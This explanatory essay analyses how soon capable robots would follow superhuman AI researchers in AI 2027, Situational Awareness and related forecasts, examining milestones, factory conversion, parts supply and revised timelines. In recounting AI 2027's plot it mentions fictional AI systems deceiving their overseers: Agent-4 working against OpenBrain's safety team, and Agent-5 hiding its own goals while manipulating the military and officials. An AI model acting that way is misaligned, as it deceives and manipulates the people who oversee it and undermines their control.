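# How soon after superhuman AI researchers would capable robots arrive? The short delay assumed in AI 2027, Situational Awareness and similar scenarios

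## What the scenarios claim and how the delay is counted

Several widely read scenarios of fast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) describe the same order of events. AI systems first take over AI research, and then capable robots arrive in large numbers within months or a few years. The *robot lag* is the time between a stated milestone in thinking and a stated milestone in robots. The shorter the lag, the sooner after the first milestone AI could transform mining, construction and warfare as well as work done on computers.

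In AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, an AI system surpasses the best human AI researchers in August 2027, and factories are making a million robots a month by the end of 2028. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner expects AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI) to compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. According to *Situational Awareness Summarized*, a digest of his essays, he also regards robotics as mostly a problem of algorithms. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note, describes three stages of accelerating physical production: people working under AI direction, then robot factories, then nanotechnology.

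### The milestones

A *superhuman AI researcher* is an AI system that matches the best human in every part of AI research, works faster, and costs so little that a company can run many copies. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a companion paper to AI 2027, specifies that the system works 30 times faster than the best researchers and that the company can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers. The paper estimates that such a system would speed up algorithmic progress 25-fold, so one week with it would yield as much progress as 25 weeks without AI help. This estimate rests mostly on surveys of AI researchers, and Kokotajlo and Lifland say that the forecast as a whole relies on intuitive judgement.

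A *superintelligence* is an AI system much better than the best human at every cognitive task. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's version, the gap between the AI and the best human professional in each field is twice the gap between the best professional and the median one.

The difference between these two milestones matters a good deal for robots. A superhuman AI researcher need not be able to design a robot hand, lay out an assembly line or find a second supplier of magnets. A superintelligence can do all of these by definition, because they are cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect general abilities to improve alongside research ability, and anyone who counts the delay from the superhuman AI researcher is relying on that forecast.

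A *general-purpose robot* can do many different physical jobs, including some it was not specifically built for. A welding arm in a car plant does not qualify, nor does a self-driving car, which handles many situations but only drives. A general-purpose robot need not look like a person. Kokotajlo said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that he also counts autonomous vehicles and machines for factories, mines and building sites as robots. Forethought expects many humanoids at first because most existing equipment is designed for human bodies.

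### Why thinking would come first

Forethought gives several reasons for expecting AI to automate cognitive work before physical work. The tasks in a field such as AI research are less varied than the physical tasks in an economy. They also produce documents, meeting notes and perhaps screen recordings that an AI system can learn from, whereas data on physical tasks is expensive to gather. Entirely virtual tasks also avoid many real-world frictions.

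The order is partly a choice by AI companies, which are trying to automate their own research before other work, such as that of lawyers. Kokotajlo therefore expects most people to still be doing their jobs much as they do today when superintelligence appears inside the companies.

Software improvements also spread much faster than hardware improvements. A company that has trained a powerful AI system can run millions of copies straight away, but even a perfect humanoid robot would take years to manufacture in the millions. Kokotajlo and Lifland concentrate on software for a similar reason, since a company can use a better algorithm almost immediately, while a better chip takes a long time to produce at scale. Forethought also compares growth rates. AI chips double their computation per dollar about every two years, algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, and robot technology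 does so perhaps every one to four years. The last range is a guess, and at its fast end robots would be improving faster than chips, so this argument is weaker than the one about copying.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), also from Forethought, predicts that AI would speed up research most in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, and less where researchers need slow or expensive experiments. Robotics involves both kinds of research, since engineers can train a robot in simulation but have to test the wear on its gearbox in real time.

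Something similar happens within AI research. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that an AI system with superhuman coding ability makes coding about 100 times faster, yet they estimate only a fivefold gain in algorithmic progress, because researchers still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. Let *p* be the share of a project's duration that is *irreducible physical time*, the part that faster thinking cannot shorten, such as curing, shipping, machining or wear testing. If everything else goes *s* times faster, the project takes *p* + (1 − *p*)/*s* of its old duration. With *p* = 0.3 and *s* = 30, values chosen only for illustration, the project takes 32% of its old duration, which makes it about three times faster. With the same *p*, even an unlimited increase in *s* would make the project only about 3.3 times faster.

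### AI-directed human labour

AI systems could use human workers to do physical tasks before capable robots arrive. In *AI-directed human labour*, an AI system instructs people step by step through a phone, an earpiece or augmented-reality glasses. It watches through a camera, tells the worker where each part goes and corrects mistakes. Kokotajlo calls such a worker a "moist robot". Forethought expects this arrangement to come before fully autonomous factories because it requires progress only in AI's ability to think.

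Forethought puts the possible gain in physical output at about tenfold, rounded down from 12. Individual workers become roughly twice as productive, better organisation of firms triples output, and the number of manual workers doubles as people leave cognitive jobs that AI has taken over. This estimate looks generous because it assumes that instruction can make average workers as good as the best or better, yet some of the best workers owe their advantage to manual skill that comes only with practice. Forethought notes that regulation and people's ability to adapt would affect the speed of adoption.

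It is also unclear how many people such an economy would need. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, asks whether thousands of directed workers could fill the gaps left by millions of robots. The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks the number would be far larger, perhaps tens of millions. The jobs that robots cannot finish are scattered across mines, forests and telephone poles, and somebody has to be at each place.

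A high rate of robot production does not imply that robots are building them. A factory could make a million robots a month while people do most of the assembly.

### Where the count starts and where it ends

In a hypothetical timeline, a company has a superhuman AI researcher in month 0. It develops superintelligence in month 6 and releases it to the public in month 12. A working prototype of a general-purpose robot exists in month 18. Factories reach a million robots a month in month 36 and a billion a year in month 84.

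| Counted from | To a working prototype | To a million robots a month | To a billion robots a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | 18 months | 36 months | 84 months |
| Superintelligence | 12 months | 30 months | 78 months |
| Public release | 6 months | 24 months | 72 months |

The robot lag in this history is six months, seven years, or one of the values between, depending on which events mark its start and end. Two forecasters could agree on every event and still seem to disagree by a factor of 14. The end events are also further apart than they sound. A billion robots a year is about 83 times a million a month (12 million a year), so getting from one to the other takes more than six doublings of output.

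Real forecasts have the same problem. Cotra writes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. AGI is a particularly bad starting point for measuring the delay. OpenAI defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and in another issue of Planned Obsolescence Cotra disputes a claim that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 already met that definition. If "work" includes physical work, AGI would also include much of what capable robots do, which would leave little delay to measure.

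Cotra distinguishes three levels of automation, both for AI research and for the whole physical supply chain that produces and runs AI systems, from power plants to chip factories. At *adequacy*, machines could keep some output going if every human stopped work. At *parity*, removing the AI systems would slow the sector more than removing the people would. At *supremacy*, output would rise if the people left. Making a million robots a month requires none of these levels, since humans may still work throughout the supply chain.

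A production rate also leaves out how long the robots last. Lee gives the example of a robot that has to go back to the factory after a week because an elbow motor has worn out. At a million robots a month, the stock would build up to 120 million if each robot worked for ten years, but only to about 230,000 if each failed after a week and was not repaired.

A later date for the start event is often confused with a longer lag. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the group behind AI 2027, predicts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did. The robot milestone might also come later by the same amount, or by less, because ordinary robotics would keep improving in the meantime and the AI systems would start with more and better robots.

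### Five steps between the AI and the robots

The work between the two milestones divides into five steps.

1. Learning to control robots. Developers need a *robot policy*, the trained software that turns sensor readings into movements, and it has to work on varied tasks in unfamiliar places.
2. Designing and testing hardware. Engineers, human or artificial, have to arrive at a body that is strong, dexterous and cheap enough, and run copies of it until they know what breaks.
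3. Converting or building factories. *Plant conversion* means changing an existing factory to make a different product, with new tools, layout, suppliers and training.
4. Securing parts. Every joint needs an *actuator*, usually a motor with a gearbox or screw, sensors and electronics, and a million robots need tens of millions of them.
5. Robots building more robots. Growth now depends on the *doubling time*, the time in which the stock of robots becomes twice as large.

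People disagree about which step would be slowest. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence to learn to control robots very quickly and thinks producing so many of them would take longer. Cotra leans towards the view that today's humanoids are not very useful mainly because the AI controlling them is poor, while Lee doubts that their hands, durability and repair costs are anywhere near good enough.

The steps overlap, so adding up their durations overstates the lag. Suppose control takes 8 months, design 10, factories 12 and parts 14. Done one after another, they take 44 months. If all four start on the same day, they take 14. More realistically, work on factories and parts starts only once the design is finished, so the total is 10 + 14 = 24 months, and the work on control fits within that time.

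Some stages of developing and producing robots can overlap more than others. Developers can train a policy on existing robots while engineers design the next one, although a new hand with different sensors will require some retraining. A company can buy buildings, hire workers and order standard motors before it has settled the design. It needs a finished drawing of a part before it can cut the mould, and if it orders special tools early, it risks scrapping them after a failed test. Robots can start helping in factories as soon as they can do any useful job there, well before they could run a plant alone. AI-directed human labour allows more overlap, because people can build the factories while the robot policies are still poor.

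### Kinds of evidence

Nobody has yet observed the delay between superhuman AI researchers and capable robots, so all the evidence about it is indirect. Comparing robots with cars by weight or materials can give a rough upper limit on how many robots existing plants could make, but it leaves out the time needed to convert the plants. Growth models calculate how fast robots would multiply under given assumptions about cost and output, without testing whether those assumptions are right. The conversion of American car plants in 1942 is an example of an industry changing its products in a hurry, but human managers ran it and the new products were not robots.

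Robot-learning experiments measure what present methods can do, but superhuman AI researchers might find better ones. Engineering records can help estimate how much of a project is spent building, waiting and testing, at least when humans do the thinking. Humanoid production figures for 2025 and 2026 give the starting point for any increase, but they don't show how many robots are doing useful work. Data on parts supply can show which components are scarce or slow to arrive, but cannot rule out a redesign that avoids them. Forecasters who expect a longer delay draw on experience of slow roll-outs that is hard to model, and they too are guessing about AI systems that nobody has built.

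## The robot dates in AI 2027

Kokotajlo wrote *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American AI company, and its Chinese rival DeepCent. It splits into two endings in October 2027, after OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4, the company's superhuman AI researcher, is working against them. In the *race ending*, an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. In the *slowdown ending*, OpenBrain spends a few months rebuilding its AI so that people can read its reasoning. Robot production reaches a million a month in 2028 in both endings, though about half a year apart.

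### The race ending

AI 2027 gives a date for each AI milestone in its race ending. A superhuman coder, which does the coding work of AI research better and more cheaply than the best human, arrives in March 2027. The superhuman AI researcher follows in August and superintelligence in December.

In AI 2027, robots arrive in large numbers in 2028. By the middle of that year Agent-5, the successor to Agent-4, is far better than the top human experts in every field, and OpenBrain releases it to the public. Agent-5 also convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while the Chinese AI makes the same argument about America in Beijing. Both governments set up *special economic zones*, areas where an AI plans production and the state waives red tape, and companies fill them with new factories and laboratories. By the end of the year the zones are producing a million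 new robots a month. By late 2029 they are so crowded that more zones open around the world, and by early 2030 the robot economy has filled those and large parts of the ocean.

| Counted from | To a million robots a month (end of 2028) | To overcrowded zones (late 2029) |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher, August 2027 | 16 months | about 27 months |
| Superintelligence, December 2027 | 12 months | about 23 months |
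| Agent-5's public release, around mid-2028 | about 6 months | about 17 months |

The six-month lag is the least certain of these. The chapter opens in mid-2028 but doesn't say when the zones open or when the first plant starts converting. Agent-5 could have designed the robots earlier in the year, so the six months might cover only the factory work.

The million robots a month probably come from the American and Chinese zones together, since the figure follows a description of both. The chapter doesn't give the number of humanoids among them or the total number of robots in the zones by late 2029. As a rough estimate, if output starts 2029 at a million a month and doubles over the year, the zones make about 15 million robots by November. American car plants take about 15 months to make that many cars.

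### How the factories start

The growth begins in existing factories. Superintelligent AI designs robots that are better than today's and cheaper to make, and companies convert their plants to produce them. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion by then, so a fraction of a percent of its shares would pay for all the factories it needs (half a percent would be $50 billion). The factories' owners expect huge profits and are eager to work with it.

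Very large numbers of people do the early physical work under AI direction, so the zones can start up before anyone has a good robot. Workers who have lost their jobs to AI move to the zones for very high pay and a share of the profits, and Agent-5 instructs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. In the slowdown ending, AIs also phone every supplier and potential supplier to track parts.

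The zones remove the usual delays for permits and reviews. But Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that not everything can happen inside them. The first robot plants might be converted car factories in Detroit, with human workers, in the middle of an ordinary city. He suggests small zones of a few blocks there. Without them, the waiver would help new factories on empty land more than the conversions that produce the first robots.

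The zones then make some consumer goods and weapons, but mainly they make robots and machines that help to build better factories, which make more advanced robots. At first the zones buy their materials and energy from the human economy. By the time they are about as large as that economy and need their own mines and power plants, their factories have already made huge quantities of mining equipment and solar panels. Kokotajlo and his co-authors estimate that a fully autonomous zone economy would double in about a year, based partly on the fact that a modern car factory makes its own weight in cars in less time than that. Trade with the human economy would shorten the doubling time.

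### Five times faster than the war

AI 2027 models this on the Second World War, when the United States and other countries converted car factories to make planes and tanks. A footnote says the conversion in the scenario goes about five times faster. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors call this "a reasonable guess" for what a million superintelligences could achieve, allowing for bottlenecks, and add that they are "very uncertain".

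AI 2027 doesn't specify which wartime conversion time it divides by five. Alexander's example is Willow Run, a factory that was producing a bomber an hour three years after the American government asked Ford to build it. A fifth of three years is about seven months, which is close to the half-year from mid-2028 to the end of that year. Yet Alexander describes the scenario as cutting three years to one, a factor of three. The two figures are consistent if the year starts with superintelligence and the seven months start with the conversion, which would leave about five months to design the robots and obtain the plants.

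A fivefold speed-up is a strong claim because physical work that can't be sped up could make up at most 20% of the wartime duration, even if everything else took no time. If everything else went 30 times faster, the limit would be about 17%. Building the machine tools, shipping them, installing them and running the first faulty batches would all have to fit into that share, except for any steps that a better plan avoids.

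The only recent example in the footnotes is one of the world's largest data centres, which Elon Musk built in about 10% of the normal time, according to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia. AI 2027 takes this claim "with a massive grain of salt" and says that it would otherwise have projected much faster growth. Even if Huang is right, the example is a weak guide to robots. Data centre builders mostly install chips and racks that are already mass-produced, whereas a new robot needs tools and parts that nobody has yet made in quantity.

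### The slowdown ending

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives four months later than in the race ending, but the robots arrive about six months sooner.

By February 2028 OpenBrain has an AI called Safer-3, which is better than top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. The United States and China both announce special economic zones that month. Safer-3 designs new robots at superhuman speed, so the delay now comes from buying and assembling equipment and from making and moving the machines. Safer-4, a superintelligence, follows in April. By May the zones are running, and the new robots match or exceed human dexterity for most types of movement. One can walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee, a test that Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed.

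| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | August 2027 |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| Special economic zones | 2028, no month given | announced in February 2028, running by May |
| A million robots a month | end of 2028 | mid-2028 (projected) |
| Lag from superhuman AI researcher | 16 months | about 10 months |
| Lag from superintelligence | 12 months | about 2 months |
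| The following year | zones overcrowded by late 2029 | robots commonplace in 2029 |

The two-month lag is misleading because the factory work starts in February, before superintelligence exists. Counted from the announcement of the zones, the lag is about four months. The factor of five assumes that a million superintelligences are in charge, but for roughly half of those four months the AI running the conversion is Safer-3.

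AI 2027 does not explain why robots arrive earlier in the slowdown ending than in the race ending. One possible reason is that OpenBrain has used up most of its lead by February, so both governments feel they have to start building at once. Another is that in the race ending Agent-5, which secretly has its own goals, cares much more about reliability than speed and prefers to win people's trust before it expands.

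The mid-2028 figure is also weaker than it looks, because it is a projection made in February. AI 2027 never says that the factories met it, only that robot numbers were still growing exponentially in October. The figure also includes autonomous vehicles and specialised assembly-line equipment as well as humanoids. Many of the new robots cannot move around and are closer to machine tools.

AI 2027 also doesn't explain how production reaches a million robots a month. American plants make about a million cars a month, and the scenario suggests that converting 10% of the plants might yield 100,000 robots a month, or one for each car they used to make. The other 900,000 could come from converting more plants, making several small robots in place of each car, or using factories that never made cars.

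### How the AIs learn to control the robots

The race ending doesn't explain how anyone solves robot control. Superintelligences design the robots, factories build them, and they work.

According to a short footnote in the slowdown ending, the AIs still need real-world experience and experiments, but far less than human robotics experts would. They have developed excellent simulations and methods for *sim-to-real transfer*, which means training a robot policy in simulation and then using it on a physical robot. By 2027, companies such as Tesla have also built large fleets of robots, which supply more data than robotics has ever had.

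These are reasons to expect fast progress, but they don't explain how the robots would acquire the skill. The footnote doesn't estimate how much robot data the AIs would need, or describe how they would simulate things that are hard to model, such as a hand closing on something soft. The large fleets are also a forecast. If companies have built few robots by the time superhuman AI researchers arrive, the AIs will have less data to learn from.

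According to another footnote, large AIs in data centres control the robots over the internet, and smaller AIs inside the robots handle simple jobs when the connection fails. A robot controlled this way could plan very well. It would still need to react within a fraction of a second when something slips, and the footnote doesn't explain how it would learn to do that.

### What has to go right

The robot dates depend first on the speed of AI progress. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think progress could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than they describe for 2027. In the race ending, superintelligence comes four months after the superhuman AI researcher. At a fifth of the speed, it would take 20 months, and the lag from the superhuman AI researcher to a million robots a month would grow from 16 months to 32, even if the factories worked just as fast. In a November 2025 note,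 they explained that 2027 was their most likely year for AGI when they published but their median forecasts were somewhat later, so the end of 2028 was never their median date for the robots.

Governments also have to approve the zones. In the race ending, Agent-5 lobbies for them, advises senior officials and manages the job losses so skilfully that people are happy for AI to replace them. In the slowdown ending, most of the public wants AI development to stop and OpenBrain's net approval is around −20%, but the President goes ahead because he wants to beat China. A real government facing such opposition might delay the zones for a year or refuse them. Alexander doubts that this would happen, arguing that a long delay would amount to national suicide if a country expected its rival to grow much faster with full automation.

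Much of that argument depends on the arms race, which also takes some of the factories' output. Many of the new machines are drones and missiles, and the Pentagon gets priority for the robots. The race is necessary to start the zones but perhaps not to keep them growing, since in the slowdown ending, robot production continues to rise after America and China make peace in July 2028.

The money seems easier to find. In the scenario, investors put trillions of dollars into the zones, and Alexander expects them to be eager to buy into a superintelligence. He notes that OpenAI was already worth more in 2025 than all American carmakers except Tesla combined. But car plants don't make motors, gearboxes and sensors in the sizes that robots need, so owning a car company doesn't give OpenBrain those parts.

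Those parts have to come from the rest of the economy. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think trade would have a huge effect early on, when the zones still depend on outside supplies and there is plenty of existing equipment to take over. Trade makes the first million robots easier to build, because the zones can grow without waiting for their own mines. But even if AI finds every spare gearbox that already exists, someone still has to make more, so a supplier that can't expand quickly could delay the zones' growth.

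### The authors' later forecasts

Since 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project have revised their AI timelines several times. Their updates focus on the *automated coder*, a system so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. In August 2026 the group found that real progress was running at about 70–90% of the scenario's speed. At 75% of the scenario's speed, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Kokotajlo also considered 60%, which would mean early 2028. The group's forecasts had become slightly shorter overall, and by early October 2026 it had not published a newer timelines update.

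These dates can be converted into robot dates by assuming the lag stays the same, though none of them is itself a forecast about robots. In the race ending, 21 months pass between the arrival of the superhuman coder and the production of a million robots a month. The automated coder is a slightly easier milestone, so the lag after it is probably a little longer.

| Basis | Automated coder | A million robots a month, 21 months later |
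|---|---|---|
| Race ending as published | March 2027 (superhuman coder) | December 2028 |
| 75% of the scenario's speed | mid-2027 | spring 2029 |
| 60% of the scenario's speed | early 2028 | late 2029 |
| Kokotajlo's median, April 2026 | mid-2028 | spring 2030 |
| Kokotajlo's earlier median | late 2029 | summer 2031 |

If slower progress delayed the automated coder, it would probably also lengthen the nine months between the superhuman coder and superintelligence. At 75% speed those nine months become 12, and at 60% they become 15. The robots would then arrive in mid-2029 or the spring of 2030, assuming the factory work still takes a year.

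*AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from AI Futures Project, implies a similar date. In it, America and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction, but it assumes superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments had not acted. Adding the 12-month delay from *AI 2027*'s race ending gives a million robots a month in 2031.

The group's current forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. A company can train a better AI if the government leaves it alone, but robots may need more than that, because in both endings they depend on governments actively helping by creating zones and waiving rules.

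The model in the August update now includes the time needed to train an AI before software improvements take effect, which makes very fast progress after the automated coder less likely. Lifland expects faster progress than the model predicts, mainly because AI would also automate hardware research, hardware production and the wider economy. Brendan Halstead, the update's third author, thinks that if the model included hardware research, the step from the automated coder to an AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would be quite unlikely to take more than five years. Neither Lifland nor Halstead gives a date for robots.

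### A co-author's doubts

Alexander himself is sceptical of the fast automation, though he says that the team's forecasters "have done their homework" and that he can only object on the basis of "vague heuristics". But it is reasonable to apply the general rule that large industrial projects take longer than planners expect, because nobody has ever managed a conversion this fast.

He also gives the case against his own doubts. Willow Run moved quickly because it had almost unlimited money and government support, talented managers, and Ford's existing ability to build and staff factories. On this argument, superintelligences would have all of these advantages and far more talent, so they could do in one year what officials in the 1940s did in three.

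But Willow Run already had the money and the support, and it still took three years, so more of either would not have helped much. Nearly all of the threefold or fivefold gain would have to come from better design and management, for example through fewer mistakes, less time spent training workers and no waiting for parts that somebody forgot to order. An AI that speaks to every worker and supplier could plausibly save a lot of time in these ways. A fivefold speedup is believable if managers in the 1940s spent most of their time sorting out confusion, but not if they spent most of it waiting for machine tools.

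## Robots in Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in 2024, ten months before AI 2027. He had recently left OpenAI and founded an investment firm focused on AGI. The essay is 165 pages long and spends about one page on robots. The main passage, in the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, answers the objection that robotics lags so far behind that it will hold back AI's effects on the physical world. Aschenbrenner writes that he used to have some sympathy for this objection but now thinks robots won't be a barrier.

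### The sequence and its dates

Aschenbrenner expects AGI by 2027, meaning AI that can do practically any job a person could do remotely, including the whole job of an AI researcher. This definition leaves out robotics, which he says might take longer. Once AGI arrives, AI companies would run perhaps 100 million automated researchers, soon at 10 or even 100 times human speed. The result would be an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI progresses rapidly because AI systems do the research that improves AI. This would produce superintelligence, which would solve robotics. An *industrial explosion* would follow, in which physical production grows faster and faster because robots and factories build more robots and factories.

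| Step | Main version | Slower version |
|---|---|---|
| AI does the work of AI researchers | 2027 | over 90% of it in 2027/28 |
| Superintelligence | 2028 | 2028/29 |
| Capable robots | no date | no date |
| Industrial explosion | no date, apparently the 2030s | no date |

Elsewhere in the chapter he puts superintelligence at "the end of the decade", so 2030 is also within his range.

Situational Awareness says robots might cause "a few years of delay", but no more than that. It doesn't define when the delay starts or ends. The delay probably starts around superintelligence, since the objection the essay is answering assumes that AI can already do the thinking. It seems to end when robots can build factories themselves, because the essay counts the first increase in production as part of the delay. If "a few" means two to four, robots would reach that point between 2030 and 2032 in the essay's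 main scenario, and between 2032 and 2034 if superintelligence arrives in 2030. These dates are only an interpretation of the text, and they don't correspond to a million robots a month, since the essay never says how many robots there would be.

### Robotics as a machine-learning problem

Aschenbrenner's argument has three premises:

1. Robot hardware is "well on its way to being solved", so what remains is mostly a machine-learning problem.
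2. Automated AI researchers will be extremely good at machine learning.
3. There will be hundreds of millions of them, and they can work on robots as well as on AI itself.

He concludes that they will very likely find the algorithms that make robots work, if human researchers haven't found them first.

He also says robots have fallen behind chatbots because developers could train language models on the whole internet, but nobody has a similarly large dataset of robot actions. He suggests starting with a model that already understands text and images, then training it with synthetic data, simulation and reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error.

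Cotra and Lee note that roboticists disagree about the first premise. Even the software still needs a lot of work. Sergey Levine, whose company Physical Intelligence has robots that fold laundry and try to clean unfamiliar kitchens, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that this work was still "the very, very early beginning".

If the hardware needs much more work, Aschenbrenner's argument is weaker but doesn't fail, because a superintelligence could also design better hands and motors. But it would have to build and test them, and his case for speed is based on problems that researchers can solve on a computer.

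Even if all three premises are true, they show only that someone will find the algorithms. Whether robots arrive within a few years also depends on testing and manufacturing. Aschenbrenner accepts this, and lists the machine-learning work, physical tests that take longer than simulated ones, and the first increase in production as possible causes of delay. But his "few years" is a judgement about the total, made without estimating how long any of these would take.

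### From human workers to robot factories

Aschenbrenner expects AI systems to direct human factory workers at first, and swarms of robots to run the factories soon afterwards. In a June 2024 interview with Patel, he described the early period as "supercharging factory workers", according to *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a set of notes by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Aschenbrenner doesn't say how many workers this would take or how much more they would produce.

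Situational Awareness explains in a footnote why the second step matters so much. Factories could in principle already build more factories until they cover the planet, but the supply of labour prevents this today. A second car plant needs a second workforce, and if a country keeps adding plants while its population stays the same, each new plant adds less than the one before. Robots would remove this limit because factories could make their own workers. Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories quickly covering the Nevada desert.

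He thinks economic growth could then reach 30% a year or more, "quite possibly multiple doublings a year". At 30% a year, an economy doubles in about 2.6 years and is almost 14 times as large after ten. With two doublings a year, it becomes four times as large every year. The doubling time of about one year for AI 2027's robot economy falls between these two rates. In a later chapter he gives only the lower figure, tens of percent a year.

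Aschenbrenner argues that such a jump has precedents, using the economist Robin Hanson's estimates of how long the world economy took to double: 860 years under farming, 58 years after about 1730 and 15 years after about 1903. Growth of 30% a year would cut the doubling time from 15 years to 2.6, a speed-up of almost six times. The last two speed-ups were about 15 times and four times, so this one would not be out of line with history, although three or four past changes are a very small sample. In his table's row for superintelligence, he enters 2030 with a question mark and leaves the doubling time blank.

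The growth figures don't help to show when capable robots would arrive. Situational Awareness says they follow fairly directly from economists' growth models, but it gets them by assuming that machines can already do all human labour, including physical labour.

### How he deals with bottlenecks

Aschenbrenner spends many pages on what might slow down automated AI research, but mentions the possible causes of delay for robots only in one parenthetical remark.

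He thinks computing power for experiments is the most important limit on AI research, so he expects a million times more research effort to make progress only about ten times faster. The automated researchers would achieve this speedup by testing ideas on small models, avoiding bugs and learning to predict experiments' results. Colleagues at AI companies told him that avoiding mistakes and running only the most informative experiments could reduce the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten.

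Some of this would carry over to robotics, since a researcher who prepares carefully will also waste fewer tests on a robot hand. But in AI research, a more efficient algorithm also frees computing power for the next experiment, while a better robot policy doesn't produce more test robots. If a millionfold increase in effort speeds up research only tenfold when the experiments run on chips, the speed-up could be smaller when they run on robots.

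Aschenbrenner reports an objection from a friend, James Bradbury, that is even more relevant to robots. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning but contribute little to the most advanced AI systems, which Bradbury attributes to a lack of computing power. Aschenbrenner replies that many academics work on the wrong problems, don't know what AI companies have learned, and can't work at 100 times human speed. That is a decent answer for AI research, but in robotics, hundreds of millions of automated researchers might have to share a few thousand robots, which would put them in much the same position as Bradbury's academics.

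He answers the problem of physical experiments with simulation. In a footnote, he says that even robots doing experiments at ten times human speed would be the "slow version", because superintelligences would do as much research as they could in simulation. One of his examples is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. But AlphaFold learned from protein structures that biologists spent decades measuring, and he notes earlier that robotics has no large dataset of actions. Robots that work ten times faster than people also can't help develop the first capable robots.

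Aschenbrenner also responds to economists' objection that if AI automates 70% of a job, the remaining 30% soon limits the pace. He agrees, but says he is talking about one small part of the economy, and that people may still be getting ordinary haircuts while AI research speeds up. This answer doesn't work for an industrial explosion, which involves mines, power plants, transport and parts suppliers, so the remaining human jobs would limit its pace. AI-directed workers could do those jobs for a while, but their number can't double every year.

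Aschenbrenner gives more weight to the difficulty of physical construction when he writes about data centres. He argues that the main limit on the largest ones will be "industrial mobilization", especially finding 100 gigawatts of power, and that American projects get stuck in reviews and permits for a decade. Robot factories would need land, power and permits too. He expects society to resist their rapid spread, but thinks military competition might force governments to remove the barriers.

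### Compared with AI 2027

Aschenbrenner expects robots soon because he thinks the missing part is software. AI 2027 also predicts them soon, on the grounds that superintelligent managers could convert factories far faster than people did in the Second World War.

AI 2027 has pages on special economic zones, workers and factories, but only a footnote on how the AIs learn to control robots. Aschenbrenner gives reasons to expect that AI will solve control, but has only one clause on production. In his interview with Patel, he brings up the Second World War only to show how much governments will spend when they feel threatened. Mowshowitz answers that most of the Allied spending came after the war had begun, which suggests that governments might start mobilising for robots late.

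Combining the two accounts gives a fuller case for a short lag, but it is no more likely to be true, because both parts have to be right. If the software is late, the converted factories will make robots that can't do much. The 12 months between superintelligence and a million robots a month in AI 2027's race ending would fall well within Aschenbrenner's few years. His account is more cautious, even though he says less about what could go wrong.

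### Too fast or too slow

Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024), published two weeks later, is the most direct criticism of the robots passage. The reviewer agrees that AI will soon outsmart people and improve its own algorithms, but expects the robot revolution to take decades at best. Robot factories would need materials mined and transported by more robots, which would themselves have to come from the factories. A company also can't make far more of one advanced product unless its suppliers make far more of every component. Someone has to approve the plans, and anything people have to do is slow. The reviewer cites the physics laboratory CERN, which spent $20 million and several years just planning its next large collider.

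The first robot factories could buy from existing mines, as the zones in AI 2027 do, so the point about mines and factories does not describe a real circular dependency. The point about components is much stronger. Aschenbrenner mentions that initial production would take time, but not that suppliers would also have to grow.

CERN is a less convincing example, because a collider is a one-off project with no rival about to build a better one, and AI could do much of the planning. The reviewer gives no calculation for "decades", so it is as much a guess as "a few years". The reviewer also calls it unrealistic to build both a 100-gigawatt data centre and a robot workforce within six years, meaning by 2030. Aschenbrenner gives that date for the data centre but not for the robots.

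The review ends with a list of failed predictions. In 1960, for instance, Herbert Simon suggested that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. These failures are a good reason to distrust confident forecasts about AI, but they are mostly about machine intelligence, which the reviewer does expect soon, so they are little evidence of how much longer robots would take.

Mowshowitz, by contrast, thinks Aschenbrenner's estimates for what follows look rather slow if AI really did decades of research in a year. But he sees one reason the robots might start late. Patel had asked whether a company might use its first automated researchers only to build better AI, so that nobody else would notice. Aschenbrenner expected AI to spread more gradually into other jobs, robotics and factories, but Mowshowitz thinks a company with limited computing power and a fear of government takeover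 might well do what Patel described. Nobody would then order factory equipment during the intelligence explosion.

Aschenbrenner thinks the hardest parts of an AI researcher's job would delay full automation by only a few years. *Situational Awareness Summarized* finds no real argument for that figure and takes it for a gut-level guess. His estimate of a few years for robots is also a guess with no real argument behind it. The summary also raises the possibility that 100 million researchers would get in each other's way, duplicating work and spending their time on communication.

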